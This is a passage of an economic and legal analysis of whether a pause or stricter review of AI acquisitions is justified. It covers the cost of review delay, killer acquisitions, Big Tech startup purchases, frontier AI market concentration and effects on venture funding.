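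### The Justice Department's targeted reviews

On 23 July 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had resumed targeted second requests. The department first asks for the documents and data most likely to settle its concerns, and may then close the investigation without making the companies answer the whole request. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward said the change would speed up reviews and make better use of taxpayers' money.

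Under the department's new model agreement, as Morrison & Foerster explains it, the department chooses which questions, data and employee files have priority. Each company hands over its priority material and certifies that it is complete. The department then offers a meeting with the antitrust division's leaders within 21 days, and within 14 days of that meeting it must say whether it will close the investigation, narrow the request or demand full compliance. This 35-day period starts only after both companies have certified, and the model sets no deadline for certifying.

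In return, companies agree that if the priority documents do not resolve the case, they will comply in full and then wait 60 days before closing, instead of the 30 the law requires. They also promise that if the department sues, they will not close until 10 days after the court's final judgment, so the department does not need an emergency order to stop them. For a complicated deal, the extra stage could make the review longer. Morrison & Foerster therefore suggests that companies keep preparing a full response in the meantime, which would reduce the savings.

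The new process seems better suited to a simple purchase of an AI startup than to a partnership that combines shares, cloud contracts and exclusive licences. A few documents might show whether two products compete, but working out how several contracts together affect a developer's independence takes much more. The FTC's model agreement does not include the process, so the benefit also depends on which agency takes the case. Reviews had already become shorter before July, so the new process cannot explain the fall in average review length for the first half of 2026.

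A smaller reform might help more companies. The agencies can end the initial 30-day wait early for deals that clearly raise no concern, and they could do so more often. They suspended this practice in 2021 and restored it in March 2025, but Dechert's *DAMITT Q1 2026* found that they were using it far less often than before.

### What companies lose while they wait

Delay postpones the deal's benefits and can damage the target company. The merger agreement usually stops the target from making large investments or changing its business without the buyer's consent, and the law stops the buyer from taking control before closing. Product plans can freeze, and staff unsure who their next employer will be may leave for other jobs. ACT cites a 2022 article by the law professor Samuel Weinstein, who argued that long reviews can themselves harm competition because these restrictions weaken the target.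 If the deal then collapses, the target is a weaker competitor than it was before.

Lawyers and economists are expensive too. The Justice Department's previous model agreement suggested searching the files of about 20 employees and allowed the government to question up to 12 witnesses under oath. Delay can also postpone investors' exits and leave chips or data centres idle.

Some buyers must pay a break-up fee if a deal fails. Adobe paid the design-software company Figma $1 billion in 2023 after European and British regulators objected to the acquisition. Such a fee is a serious loss for the buyer but not a loss to society, because the target receives the money.

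ACT rightly treats Verisk's failed purchase of AccuLynx as proof that delay alone can end a deal. Verisk, which sells data and software to insurers, agreed to buy AccuLynx, a software company, for $2.35 billion. It gave up on 29 December 2025 because the FTC had not finished its review by the date in the merger agreement. The FTC never announced whether the purchase was harmful, so it is unclear whether the public lost anything when the deal ended.

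### A formula for the cost of delay

Neither ACT nor Barnett estimates what a month of delay costs. A simple formula at least shows what such an estimate would depend on:

loss = G × (1 − e^(−(r + δ)T))

If a deal's gains would be worth G if it closed today, a delay of T years reduces their value to G × e^(−(r + δ)T). Here r is the yearly discount rate, which reflects people's preference for having gains sooner, and δ is the yearly rate at which the technology loses value. The loss from delay is therefore G × (1 − e^(−(r + δ)T)).

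Suppose a deal has gains of $300 million and the discount rate is 10% a year, both invented numbers. A delay of 0.9 years, Dechert's average for the first quarter of 2026, costs about $26 million if the technology keeps its value (δ = 0). If δ is 0.6, also an invented number, the technology loses about 45% of its value each year and the delay costs $140 million.

The dispute depends mainly on δ, which nobody appears to have measured for AI deals. ACT's claim that competitors overtake products within months suggests that δ is high, which is plausible when a buyer mainly wants a particular model. But buyers also want staff, customers, chips and electricity supplies, which tend to keep their value much longer. The startup can also keep improving its product during the review, even if the merger agreement limits its spending.

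The formula covers only delay, so the loss is larger if waiting might also end the deal. If the probability of collapse is a, the loss becomes G × (1 − (1 − a) × e^(−(r + δ)T)). With a 10% chance of collapse, the loss in the example rises from $26 million to $53 million when the technology keeps its value, so the risk of collapse can matter more than the wait for a deal with lasting benefits. When δ is 0.6, the loss rises only from $140 million to $156 million, because the delay alone has already destroyed much of the deal's value.

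The same numbers give a better idea of what a general pause would cost. Suppose the formula replaces the flat monthly cost of delay in the decision rule for such a pause, and the rule's other invented numbers stay the same. To break even, a 12-month pause would then need these chances of stopping a harmful deal that ordinary review would have missed:

| Gains from each harmless deal | Technology keeps its value (δ = 0) | Technology ages fast (δ = 0.6) |
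|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 5% | 27% |
| $1 billion | 17% | 91% |

A pause that delayed only modest deals could be worthwhile even if it seldom caught a harmful one, but a pause that delayed billion-dollar deals in technology that quickly becomes outdated would have to catch a harmful deal almost every time.

### Private gains and public losses

All these figures assume that G measures gains to the public. But companies may expect to profit from a merger because it will let them raise prices, which costs customers at least as much as the companies gain. If $200 million of the $300 million came from higher prices, only $100 million would count toward G. The loss at δ = 0.6 would fall from $140 million to $47 million, and customers would also keep the lower prices while the deal was on hold. Companies' own estimates of lost deal value therefore deserve caution. They may overstate the public's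 loss for this reason, or understate it because customers may gain more from a better product than its seller does.

Weak review also has drawbacks. *Merger Suits Stall Under DOJ Boss Who Opposes Blocking Deals* (Sisco and Nylen, July 2026) reported that Justice Department staff had prepared a lawsuit against TransDigm's planned $960 million purchase of Stellant Systems. Both companies make radar components for the US military. Defense Department officials feared that the deal would leave the military with a single supplier and make critical parts much more expensive. Justice Department leaders had not approved the lawsuit and were negotiating a settlement.

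Sisco and Nylen's sources said Woodward had described merger reviews largely as a tax on dealmaking and had already rejected at least two other challenges staff had recommended. The Justice Department replied that Woodward supports merger enforcement, including lawsuits, when appropriate. If the TransDigm deal did raise prices, taxpayers would pay the higher prices for years, whereas a longer review would have delayed the deal by some months.

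The FTC has been more willing to sue. In November it challenged a $3.5 billion merger of veterinary suppliers, and on 2 December it sued to stop Cintas from buying UniFirst for $5.5 billion, Robinson reports. It filed the Cintas case only two months after both companies certified that they had complied with their second requests, so a fairly quick decision can also be to sue.

Lenient federal review may not give companies the certainty they want. After the Justice Department cleared Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in 2026, a group of state attorneys general sued to block it. Several states had already sued to block the merger of the broadcasters Nexstar and Tegna. When states sue after a quick federal clearance, the dispute continues in court, where Dechert's figures suggest it could last another 6 to 12 months.

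## Whether the acquisitions remove competitors

A general pause makes most sense if many of the deals it stops would have removed a competitor. Nobody has measured what share of AI deals would do so. The nearest measurement comes from the drug industry, and the largest technology companies' purchases of startups provide weaker evidence.

### Killer acquisitions in the drug industry

In a killer acquisition, a company buys a young firm to stop a product that would compete with its own. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) gives the example of Questcor, which had a US monopoly in a type of hormone drug used for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 Questcor bought the US rights to a synthetic competitor and then did not develop it.

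An established company gains less from a new product than a startup does, because some of the new sales replace its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug costs $30 million to develop and has a 50% chance of success. A startup would earn $100 million from a success, so the project is worth $20 million to it. An established company that already earns $200 million would earn only $220 million with both drugs, so it would lose an average of $20 million by finishing the project. But if the startup succeeded alone, the established company's earnings would fall to $80 million. At a 50% chance, that is an expected loss of $60 million. The established company could therefore buy the startup for $40 million, twice what the project is worth to the startup, and still be better off after dropping the project.

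Cunningham and colleagues followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies across 25 years, including projects that changed owners. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer had a drug or project that treated the same type of disease in the same way. Projects bought by overlapping companies were 23.4% less likely to remain in development than those bought by other drug companies. Before the purchases, the two groups had progressed at about the same rate. The drop came mainly in markets with few competitors and where the buyer's patent was far from expiring. Unlike other purchases, overlapping ones also clustered just below the price at which companies must notify the FTC.

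"Killer Acquisitions" estimates that 5.3% to 7.4% of the drug company acquisitions in its sample were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year. The decision rule for a general pause used an invented figure of 10% for the share of harmful deals. If the drug estimate replaces that figure and the other numbers stay the same, a 12-month pause would need a 60% to 86% chance of stopping a harmful deal that review would have missed to satisfy the rule, up from 43%. This is a rough guide at best, since killer acquisitions are only one kind of harm. For example, a cloud company could keep a startup's product going but deny it to competitors.

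The estimate may not apply to software for other reasons too. Software lacks the well-defined classes and trial records that let outsiders follow a drug's development, and a buyer can reuse code from a discontinued product in its own. Only 22% of the inventors at the acquired drug companies ended up working for the buyer, which helped rule out hiring as the motive. AI companies are often bought for their staff, so a discontinued product is much weaker evidence of a killer acquisition. An AI product can also become outdated within months, so paying to suppress one is less attractive than paying to protect a drug patent with ten years left.

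### Startups bought by the largest technology companies

Gautier and Lamesch (2021), in *Mergers in the digital economy*, examined the 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2017. In most cases the buyer discontinued the product under its original brand, especially when the company was very young. A working paper of the same name, *Mergers in the Digital Economy*, adds that the purchases mostly strengthened the buyers' main businesses and rarely took them into new ones. Gautier and Lamesch checked for killer acquisitions and found only one possible case.

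A buyer may close a product because it failed, because the buyer only wanted the technology and staff, or because the product threatened one of its own. A count of closures does not distinguish between these reasons. It also does not compare acquired startups with those that nobody buys, many of which close their products too. Gautier's *Big Tech Acquisitions And The Ghost Products* reports that Affeldt and Kesler found a similar pattern among apps on Google's Play Store. The same five companies discontinued half of the apps they acquired, and the remaining apps collected more data about their users. A count of closures would miss this extra data collection, which is a possible harm.

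Bottan and Gautier (2025) extended this work to purchases up to 2025. They found that buyers increasingly focused on AI and bought fewer very small companies. Most of the acquired AI products were discontinued, which Bottan and Gautier take as a sign that the buyers often wanted technology and talent.

SOMO, a Dutch research group that campaigns against corporate power, keeps its own count of acquisitions by the largest technology companies. Çavuş's *Big Tech's AI Shopping Spree* lists at least 25 in 2025, up from 19 in 2024 but well below the 48 or so in 2019. Fifteen of the targets worked in AI-related markets, a category that includes chips and data centres. Five of the 25 acquired companies had already closed some or all of their services. The buyers notified the European Commission of only one acquisition, Google's $32 billion purchase of the cloud-security company Wiz. SOMO leaves out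 licence-and-hire deals unless the buyer reported them under the EU's Digital Markets Act, so the count probably misses some of the deals that matter most for AI.

It does include Google's deal with Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool. Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's leaders and get a non-exclusive license to its technology. Another coding company, Cognition, then bought the rest of Windsurf for an estimated $250 million. Çavuş asks why Google would pay almost ten times as much for only part of the company. The people were probably worth far more than the product. The deal weakened Windsurf, but its product went to a buyer that still competes with Google.

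In three other deals, the startups did leave the market for general-purpose models. Kazimirov, writing in the competition-policy publication ProMarket, describes how Inflection, Adept and Character.AI licensed their models to Microsoft, Amazon and Google respectively in 2024 and lost most or all of their staff to them. All three startups had been developing large language models, but afterwards they worked only on applications. Kazimirov does not settle whether the deals pushed them out or they could no longer keep up. Inflection, for example, had little revenue and was struggling financially. Kazimirov suggests that authorities compare such deals by how close the companies' products were, how much the buyer paid and whether a product disappeared. By these criteria, Kazimirov ranks Google's deal as the most likely to have harmed competition and Amazon's as the least likely.

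### Why the 2023 merger guidelines went unused

In December 2023 the US agencies published merger guidelines written partly with such startups in mind. The guidelines cover purchases of possible future competitors and purchases that entrench a dominant company. They also allow the agencies to challenge a series of purchases together, which is close to what critics of AI partnerships want.

In *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement*, Yale economist Snyder (2026) checked whether the agencies had used these theories. Between January 2024 and June 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft made 41 deals, and the agencies challenged none of them. Snyder studied ten of the deals closely and concluded that the 2023 guidelines offered grounds to challenge every one. Alphabet alone made a series of eight AI-related deals within 21 months, worth more than $40 billion in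 total. The agencies sued over two other technology mergers during the same period, but both were between direct competitors and raised traditional concerns.

Snyder thinks the agencies lacked evidence that a court would accept. The economic theories behind the guidelines predict harm only under certain conditions, and it may be impossible to tell whether those conditions hold until years after the deal. In 2023 a judge refused to stop Meta from buying Within, which made virtual-reality fitness apps, because the FTC had not shown that Meta would otherwise have entered that market itself.

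There may be other reasons for the lack of lawsuits. The guidelines may have deterred the worst deals, and many of the others never required a filing. The second Trump administration may also have cared less about such cases, although the Biden administration had 13 months to bring one and did not. A simpler possibility is that most of the deals were harmless. Snyder chose the ten deals partly to illustrate the new guidelines and does not claim that a court would have blocked any of them. We can therefore infer little from the lack of lawsuits about how many of the 41 deals harmed competition.

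He mainly advises relying on monopolisation cases, which agencies can bring once the effects are visible. He also wants permanent teams to track the largest platforms, so that officials already have evidence when a deal is proposed. He thinks a series of purchases may be easier to challenge than a single one, since the earlier deals leave a record.

### The ruling for Meta

The FTC's failed case over Instagram and WhatsApp shows the risk of waiting to challenge an acquisition. The FTC had to prove that Meta still held a monopoly more than a decade after it bought Instagram. The agency defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left out TikTok and YouTube, but Judge James Boasberg decided that both now competed with Meta.

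Snyder notes that the judge did not rule on whether the two purchases had removed competitors, so the decision is weak evidence that the purchases were harmless. The decision also counts against Snyder's own advice, because the monopolisation case about purchases of young companies failed. The government did win its search case against Google, but that case was about exclusive contracts.

Judging the deals earlier would also have been hard. When the FTC reviewed and allowed the Instagram purchase in 2012, Instagram had no revenue and nobody could know how large it would become. A pause would help with this only if officials learned something during it. In AI, a year might be long enough to see whether a startup's model was catching on. But the wait can weaken a startup, so its results would be a poor guide to how it would have done on its own.

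### How many frontier developers there are

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count three developers at the frontier (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and perhaps a fourth, xAI. Each of the four could plausibly claim to have the world's best model at some point in the previous two or three years. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google even though it had looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017. At that time, Google had plenty of money and compute and had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

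Other developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, follow about six months behind, and sometimes less. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, since revised) cites an independent ranking from July 2026 that put Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in third place.

A merger between two frontier developers looks more alarming if these followers don't count as competitors. Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares. US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 0.18. With four developers that have equal market shares, a merger of two would raise the index from 0.25 to 0.375. With ten, it would raise the index only from 0.10 to 0.12.

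It is also hard to say how many of these developers are independent. Amazon, for example, has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. An investor in two competitors has less reason to want a price war between them, even if it controls neither.

### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued that AI has this structure. Training a model is very expensive, but answering one more question with it costs little. A popular model also generates more user data, which could improve the model and attract more users. If they are right, mergers would only speed up consolidation that would happen anyway.

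Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, against more than $13 billion in expected revenue for OpenAI in 2025. The cost of matching a given model also falls quickly, halving every eight months by one estimate. At that rate, a competitor could match a $1 billion model for about $350 million after one year and $125 million after two. Because capability rises slowly as computing power increases, a developer can also spend far less than the leader and still build a model that is nearly as good.

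DeepSeek is their main example. OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a better one for just over $5 million, although that figure leaves out much of the cost of its research. Prices have also fallen. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for o3 and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5.

They also doubt that user data gives the leaders a lasting advantage. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and training strengthens the methods that lead to correct answers. This depends more on good problems and reliable ways of checking answers than on having many users.

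The argument is convincing for models that are a few months old but less so for the frontier, where some customers will pay a lot for the best model. Cheap competition also depends partly on developers choosing to let people download their models. Goldstein and Salib list Meta among the companies that do, but Xu and colleagues note that Meta released its Muse Spark model in 2026 without letting anyone download it.

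Goldstein and Salib conclude that governments should leave the AI market alone for now, because the chance of temporary high profits encourages innovation. This is a reason not to regulate prices, but it does not show that mergers are harmless, because it depends on several developers continuing to compete at the frontier. They also do not consider how ownership across chips, cloud services and models might affect competition, although most of the disputed partnerships involve such ownership.

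### Measuring the ties between AI companies

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to measure those links in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started from 36 model developers and gathered more than 13,000 public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026. They used a language model to extract links such as investments, supply contracts and partnerships. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most links.

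The table gives the results for ties between companies. The HHI uses each company's share of ties because the documents do not give market shares. The last column shows how many equally connected companies would produce the same HHI.

| Type of tie | Companies | Share of ties held by the most connected 10% | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51 |
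| Investment | 2,020 | 72.8% | 0.012 | 83 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38 |

Compute is the most concentrated of these, which fits the critics' worry about who controls the inputs. But the figures give equal weight to a small cloud contract and a multibillion-dollar one. The search also began with the large model developers, so it was bound to make them look central. Cen and colleagues acknowledge both limits and think an index based on revenue would probably be higher.

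They conclude that concentration has risen over time, and the share of ties held by the most connected 10% has grown since the end of 2023. But they also report a rise in the equivalent number of equal companies, which normally means that a market is becoming less concentrated. Both can happen at once if the largest companies sign more deals while many small ones join the industry. The trend is therefore hard to read as evidence that competitors are disappearing.

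### When a developer joins with a company that uses its models

Some deals join a model developer with a company that builds products on AI models, as when the data-software company Databricks bought MosaicML in 2023. Xu and colleagues built a mathematical model of when such a merger helps or hurts.

In the first of two periods, a single developer charges a product company for each use of the developer's AI model. The product company decides how much effort to put into adapting that model, and more effort makes the product better. In the second period, a rival developer arrives and the product company can switch. Its experience with the first model makes further work on that model easier, by an amount that depends on a number k. But anything the first developer has published about its technology also makes the rival's model easier to adapt.

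A merger removes the fee one company pays the other, so the merged company puts more effort into its product from the start. But it also ties the product to the developer's model, even if the rival's model would be cheaper to adapt.

The authors' formulas, with the values from one of their examples, show how much the merger's effect on consumers depends on experience. If experience makes no difference (k = 0), the merged company puts in 6.25 units of effort in each period. Separate companies put in about 3.1 units in the first period and, after the switch to the rival, about 14.1 in the second. Consumers' gain in each period is half the square of the effort, so the merger cuts their total gain from about 104 to 39. If k is 0.18, the merged company's effort in the second period rises to about 13.3, and consumers gain about 108 in total, slightly more than without the merger.

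Such mergers therefore do most harm when customers could easily switch to another AI model. Letting the merged company use the rival's AI model for some of its work reduces the harm, so an authority might do better to require such access than to block the deal. However, the main version of the economic model assumes that the rival enters the market, so it cannot show whether a wave of mergers would discourage new developers from entering.

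### What data would settle the matter

Researchers could apply the drug study's method to AI acquisitions and licence-and-hire deals. For each deal, they would need to know what the startup was building, whether the buyer had a similar product, whether the work continued and where the staff went. They could then compare deals where the products overlapped with deals where they didn't, and compare both groups with similar startups that made neither kind of deal. Much of this information is private, but the FTC could demand it under the same power it used to study AI partnerships.

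If killer acquisitions were as common in technology as in drugs, the 25 purchases on SOMO's list for 2025 would include only one or two, so a useful study would have to cover many more buyers or years. Without waiting for such a study, agencies could look for a cluster of overlapping deals priced just below the filing threshold, though this would not catch licence-and-hire deals.

To learn whether cheaper models limit the prices of frontier models, authorities need sales figures and evidence of how many customers switch when prices change. Xu and colleagues propose a test to measure the cost of switching. Teams with different amounts of experience with one model would adapt both that model and a rival model to the same standard, and researchers would compare the costs.

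The natural comparison for Inflection, Adept and Character.AI is with developers of similar size that stayed independent, such as Cohere and AI21 Labs. If most of those also stopped trying to compete with the best models, the 2024 deals probably removed little competition that would have lasted.

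## Effects on startups and their investors

A general pause on AI deals would affect founders and investors early, because most successful startups end in a sale. Venture capital funds traditionally have to return their investors' money within about ten years, so they need an exit, either a sale or a stock market listing. Economists have two opposing theories about what happens when a government makes sales harder. Funds may invest less because they were counting on a sale, or they may invest more because purchases by dominant companies had discouraged them from funding startups that might compete with those companies.

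### How common sales are

*No Exit* (Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein, 2025) charts annual exit figures back to 1985 from the National Venture Capital Association, the trade body for US venture funds. Listings often made up more than 80% of exits in the 1980s and early 1990s, but acquisitions made up more than 80% in every year from 2001 to 2023.

Those counts exclude startups that fail. Engine's *The FTC and DOJ want to rewrite merger filing rules* cites an analysis of roughly 12,000 startups between 2002 and 2020, in which 61% were acquired, 35% failed and 4% went public. Engine lobbies for startups, but its figures agree with the association's.

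Stock-market listings matter much more when exits are measured by value. Broughman and colleagues found that listings produced over 60% of the value of all exits in several years since 2000, although the comparison is rough because fewer than half of the acquisitions had a published price. A pause on acquisitions would block the usual exit for an ordinary startup, but the most valuable startups could still go public, as they often do.

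### Why the prospect of a sale attracts investment

Economists call the first theory entry for buyout. A large company can often earn more from a product than the startup that invented it, because it already has the customers, staff and data to go with it. It can therefore pay more than the startup is worth alone, and the hope of such an offer persuades people to found and fund startups. A fund that reasons this way invests when

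x × (a × A + (1 − a) × B) > K

Here x is the chance that the startup reaches an exit, a is the chance that the exit is a sale, A is the sale price, B is the startup's value if it lists or stays private, and K is the cost of the investment. Suppose, hypothetically, that x is 10%, a is 90%, A is $300 million, B is $150 million and K is $25 million. The investment is worth $28.5 million on average, so a fund would invest. If the government banned sales altogether, the average value would fall to $15 million and the fund would not invest.

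A pause is much milder than a ban. At a discount rate of 10% a year, making every buyer wait 12 months lowers the value only to about $26 million, and the fund still invests. Most new startups would lose less than that, because funds usually aim to sell within five to seven years, long after a 12-month pause would have ended.

But investors may doubt that the pause will end on time, or expect stricter rules to follow it. If they see a 20% chance that sales will stay banned, the value of the investment falls to about $23.8 million and the startup gets no money. Investors' expectations about the rules after a pause could matter more to new startups than the pause itself.

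The theory assumes that A is well above B and that the startup's owners get most of the difference. Part of that difference may be a premium for removing a competitor. This premium also attracts investment, but the public gains little from a startup whose value lies mainly in that premium.

### Why purchases can put investors off

The kill-zone theory contradicts the assumption about price. *Kill Zone* (Zingales, Kamepalli and Rajan, 2020) describes a new platform that competes with a dominant one for users. The newcomer is better, but it needs outside developers to adapt their apps to it. If these developers expect the dominant company to buy the newcomer soon, they are better off waiting, because the buyer will add the new technology to the platform they already use. The newcomer then has few apps and attracts few users, so it is worth little on its own and the dominant company can buy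 it cheaply. Investors foresee the low price and don't fund the next newcomer.

In the model, a developer adapts an app if

(1 + m) × q > s

where q is the expected improvement in quality per period, s is the cost of adapting the app, and m is the number of extra periods for which merger law keeps the two companies apart. Suppose q is 2 and the cost of adapting is spread evenly between 0 and 10 among developers. If the companies can merge at once (m = 0), 20% of developers adapt their apps. If the law makes the companies wait two more periods, 60% do. A pause raises m, so in this model it makes the newcomer more valuable and easier to fund. It does so only for startups that would otherwise sell during the pause, though, so a single 12-month pause would have a small effect here too unless people expected tougher rules afterwards.

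The model assumes that network effects are strong, meaning that each user gains from the presence of others, that switching platforms is hard, that ordinary users pay nothing, and that founders cannot credibly promise never to sell. These assumptions fit a social network better than an AI model. Businesses pay for AI models and can often change suppliers easily, and some coding tools offer several companies' models. The theory may fit AI assistants better if they become platforms that other companies write apps for.

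Zingales and colleagues call policy conclusions premature, but they expect the best rule to lie somewhere between banning all such mergers and allowing them all, since users also lose when a network stays split. They would rather make platforms work together than ban purchases, so that a newcomer's users could still reach everyone on the established platform.

Investors also have reason to avoid a dominant company's market because the company may copy a startup's product. A study of Android apps, which Zingales and colleagues cite, found that when Google seemed likely to enter developers' area, they innovated less there and moved their effort elsewhere. A pause on acquisitions would not prevent copying, and might make it more likely because the dominant company could not buy the startup instead.

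### Funding after purchases by the largest companies

To test the theory, Zingales and colleagues studied the nine software companies that Google and Facebook bought for more than $500 million each between 2006 and 2018. They measured early-stage funding for startups whose business descriptions were similar to those of the purchased companies. In the three years after a purchase, these startups' share of all venture investment in software fell by more than 40%, and their share of deals by more than 20%. Funding fell much less after comparable purchases by other software companies.

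One objection is that the similar startups had been hoping to sell to Google or Facebook and lost their likeliest buyer. Zingales and colleagues repeated the test on startups that were only moderately similar and got much the same result. This weakens the objection, but the evidence still comes from only nine purchases. They also measured investment as a share of a growing total. If venture investment in software doubled over the same years, a 40% smaller share would still mean 20% more money.

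*Technology Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (Manne, Bowman and Auer, 2022) defends the purchases more broadly. It argues that the evidence for kill zones is far weaker than supporters of the idea suggest, and that nobody has shown that allowing these purchases does more harm than tougher enforcement would, since strict rules also stop useful mergers. This is a fair criticism of anyone who wants to ban purchases because of the kill-zone paper, though that paper does not call for a ban.

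*Killers on the Road of Emerging Start-ups* (Koski, Kässi and Braesemann, 2026) used much more data, sorting startups into more than 700 product markets. It compared markets where Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook or IBM had bought a company to similar markets where none of them had. Within five years of the first purchase, the rate at which new companies entered fell by more than 20% relative to the comparison markets, in both the United States and the European Union. Venture funding fell by 56% in the EU and by more in the United States.

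These effects are large, but the purchases may not have caused all of them. In the US sample behind these figures, the affected markets started with far more funding than the comparison markets, and that lead shrank by nearly half between the third and second years before the purchase. The estimate is imprecise, but it is consistent with large companies buying into fashionable markets that were starting to cool. Koski and colleagues suggest that investors may also lose interest once a large company has bought the most promising startup.

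Other researchers find the opposite effect. In *Effects of Big Tech Acquisitions on Start-up Funding and Innovation* (2021), Prado and Bauer examined more than 32,000 venture deals and nearly 400 purchases by the five largest technology companies between 2010 and 2020. They report that the purchases raised venture funding in the same segment of the industry, but only temporarily. Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2025) compared US startups that were acquired between 2014 and 2016 with similar ones that stayed independent. They found that funding rose in the acquired startups' business areas, and that purchases by the biggest platforms had about the same effect as those by other large companies.

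Gugler, Szücs and Wohak (2023), in *Start-up Acquisitions, Venture Capital and Innovation*, studied several hundred startup acquisitions by the same five companies that Prado and Bauer studied, and found a clear fall in investment. The effect became less negative over time as the five companies competed more with each other. This may matter for AI, where several large companies can bid against each other for the same startups.

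Differences in timing probably explain some of the disagreement. A purchase may bring in other investors for a few quarters and still reduce entry over five years, so the findings of Prado and Bauer and of Koski and colleagues could both be right. Deal size may also matter, since the kill-zone paper covered only purchases above $500 million while the others included many small ones. All of these studies measure what happens after a completed purchase. None covers a pause, and stopping purchases would not necessarily have the reverse effect.

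### Funding under stricter merger rules

*Venture Capital Investments, Merger Activity, and Competition Laws around the World* (Phillips and Zhdanov, 2024) compared 45 countries from 1985 to 2018 and found that venture investment tended to be higher after periods with more mergers. This pattern would be expected if people start and fund companies in the hope of selling them to larger ones, but a strong economy could also encourage both mergers and venture investment.

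*Venture Capital Investments and Merger and Acquisition Activity Around the World* (2017) examined changes in takeover law. It found that venture activity rose after countries made takeovers easier and fell after US states passed laws against hostile takeovers. This is the best evidence that people found startups in order to sell them, because legislators probably did not have startups in mind when they changed the laws. However, laws against hostile takeovers mainly protect the managers of listed companies from unwanted bids, while a startup's owners normally want to sell. The laws are also permanent. For both reasons, the results are of little help in estimating how much a year's delay would cost.

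The most recent US evidence comes from the Biden administration's tougher enforcement. Broughman and colleagues count five challenges to purchases of startups between 2011 and 2019, or 2% of all merger challenges, and 14 between 2020 and 2023, or 15%. The count may be slightly off, because they had ChatGPT pick out the cases from government press releases and a research assistant check four of the years. The agencies sued more often and were more reluctant to settle, but they investigated about as many deals in depth as before. They issued about 50 second requests a year in both the 2010s and 2021 to 2023, though the share of eligible cases fell from about 3% to 1.8% because companies filed many more deals.

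CCIA's *Antitrust Enforcement Over-deters Acquisitions, Squeezing Smaller Startups and Venture Capital Investors* (2025) claims that antitrust enforcement acted as a "merger tax". It says that purchases of smaller startups fell sharply from mid-2021 through 2024, that more startups shut down and that funds earned less. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine that endorsed the study, technology startups' typical sale price relative to the money invested in them fell roughly tenfold.

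The CCIA represents several of the companies whose purchases the agencies were trying to stop. Timing also seriously weakens its claim. Venture funding hit a record in 2021, and the Federal Reserve then raised interest rates from near zero to more than 5% by mid-2023, which would have reduced startup prices under any merger policy. Comparing the years before and after 2021 cannot separate the effect of merger policy from that of higher interest rates.

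Broughman and colleagues think stricter enforcement probably limited exits. The number of startups worth more than $500 million kept growing after 2022, but the number of exits among them did not. Venture investment in 2023 and 2024 was lower than in the two boom years before, but it stayed close to historical highs. Broughman and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that funding can survive stricter rules, partly because startups and venture firms found other ways to pay people. Some startups let staff sell shares to outside investors through tender offers, and some venture firms moved their holdings into new funds with later deadlines.

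China's antitrust campaign against its large platforms may be a warning that blocking mergers can hurt startups. According to Broughman and colleagues, a 2025 study by Rong, Sokol, Zhou and Zhu found that venture investment and the number of new startups fell substantially in the affected industries. But the campaign went far beyond merger review and coincided with new rules on data, finance and education, so investors had many other reasons to leave.

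### Figma and iRobot

Adobe agreed in September 2022 to buy Figma, which makes design software, for $20 billion. The companies abandoned the deal 15 months later, during regulatory review, and Adobe paid Figma a $1 billion break-up fee. Figma's revenue grew by nearly half in 2024, and it went public in July 2025 at $33 a share, which valued it at about $19 billion. The shares closed at $115.50 on the first day but had fallen below $40 by the end of the year.

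Figma did very well without Adobe, but many of its owners earned no more than the sale would have paid them. Whether an owner gained depended on when they sold. At a discount rate of 10% a year, owners needed a share price of about $40 at the listing to match what Adobe had offered for December 2023. Those who sold in the offering got less. Few insiders could sell at the first day's closing price, because founders, staff and early investors usually have to hold their shares for some months after a listing. Staff who sold in a 2024 tender offer did so at a valuation of $12.5 billion, less than two-thirds of Adobe's price.

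iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, did much worse. Amazon agreed in August 2022 to buy it for $1.7 billion. The European Commission objected that Amazon could hide competing vacuum cleaners on its shopping site, and Amazon dropped the deal in January 2024. It paid a fee of $94 million. iRobot cut about 31% of its staff the same day and filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Its main manufacturer, the Chinese company Picea, took it over, and the shareholders got nothing.

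The long review hurt iRobot, which borrowed $200 million in 2023 to keep operating. Amazon lowered its offer in response. But the company was already in trouble. Its revenue had fallen from about $1.6 billion in 2021 to $1.2 billion in 2022, when the review had barely started, and cheaper Chinese vacuum cleaners were taking its customers. It had also been publicly traded since 2005, so it wasn't a startup. A quick sale would probably have saved the shareholders' money and perhaps many of the jobs. It would also have prevented Chinese ownership of a company whose products map people's homes, which is a problem for anyone who supports both strict merger review and the security case for pauses.

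These two cases aren't enough to establish what usually happens after a blocked sale. If 20% of companies fail after one, the chance that two random cases would include one failure and one success is 32%. The chance is the same if 80% fail, so one case of each kind fits either rate equally well. The two cases are also famous because their outcomes were extreme, and neither shows what would have happened if the sale had gone through.

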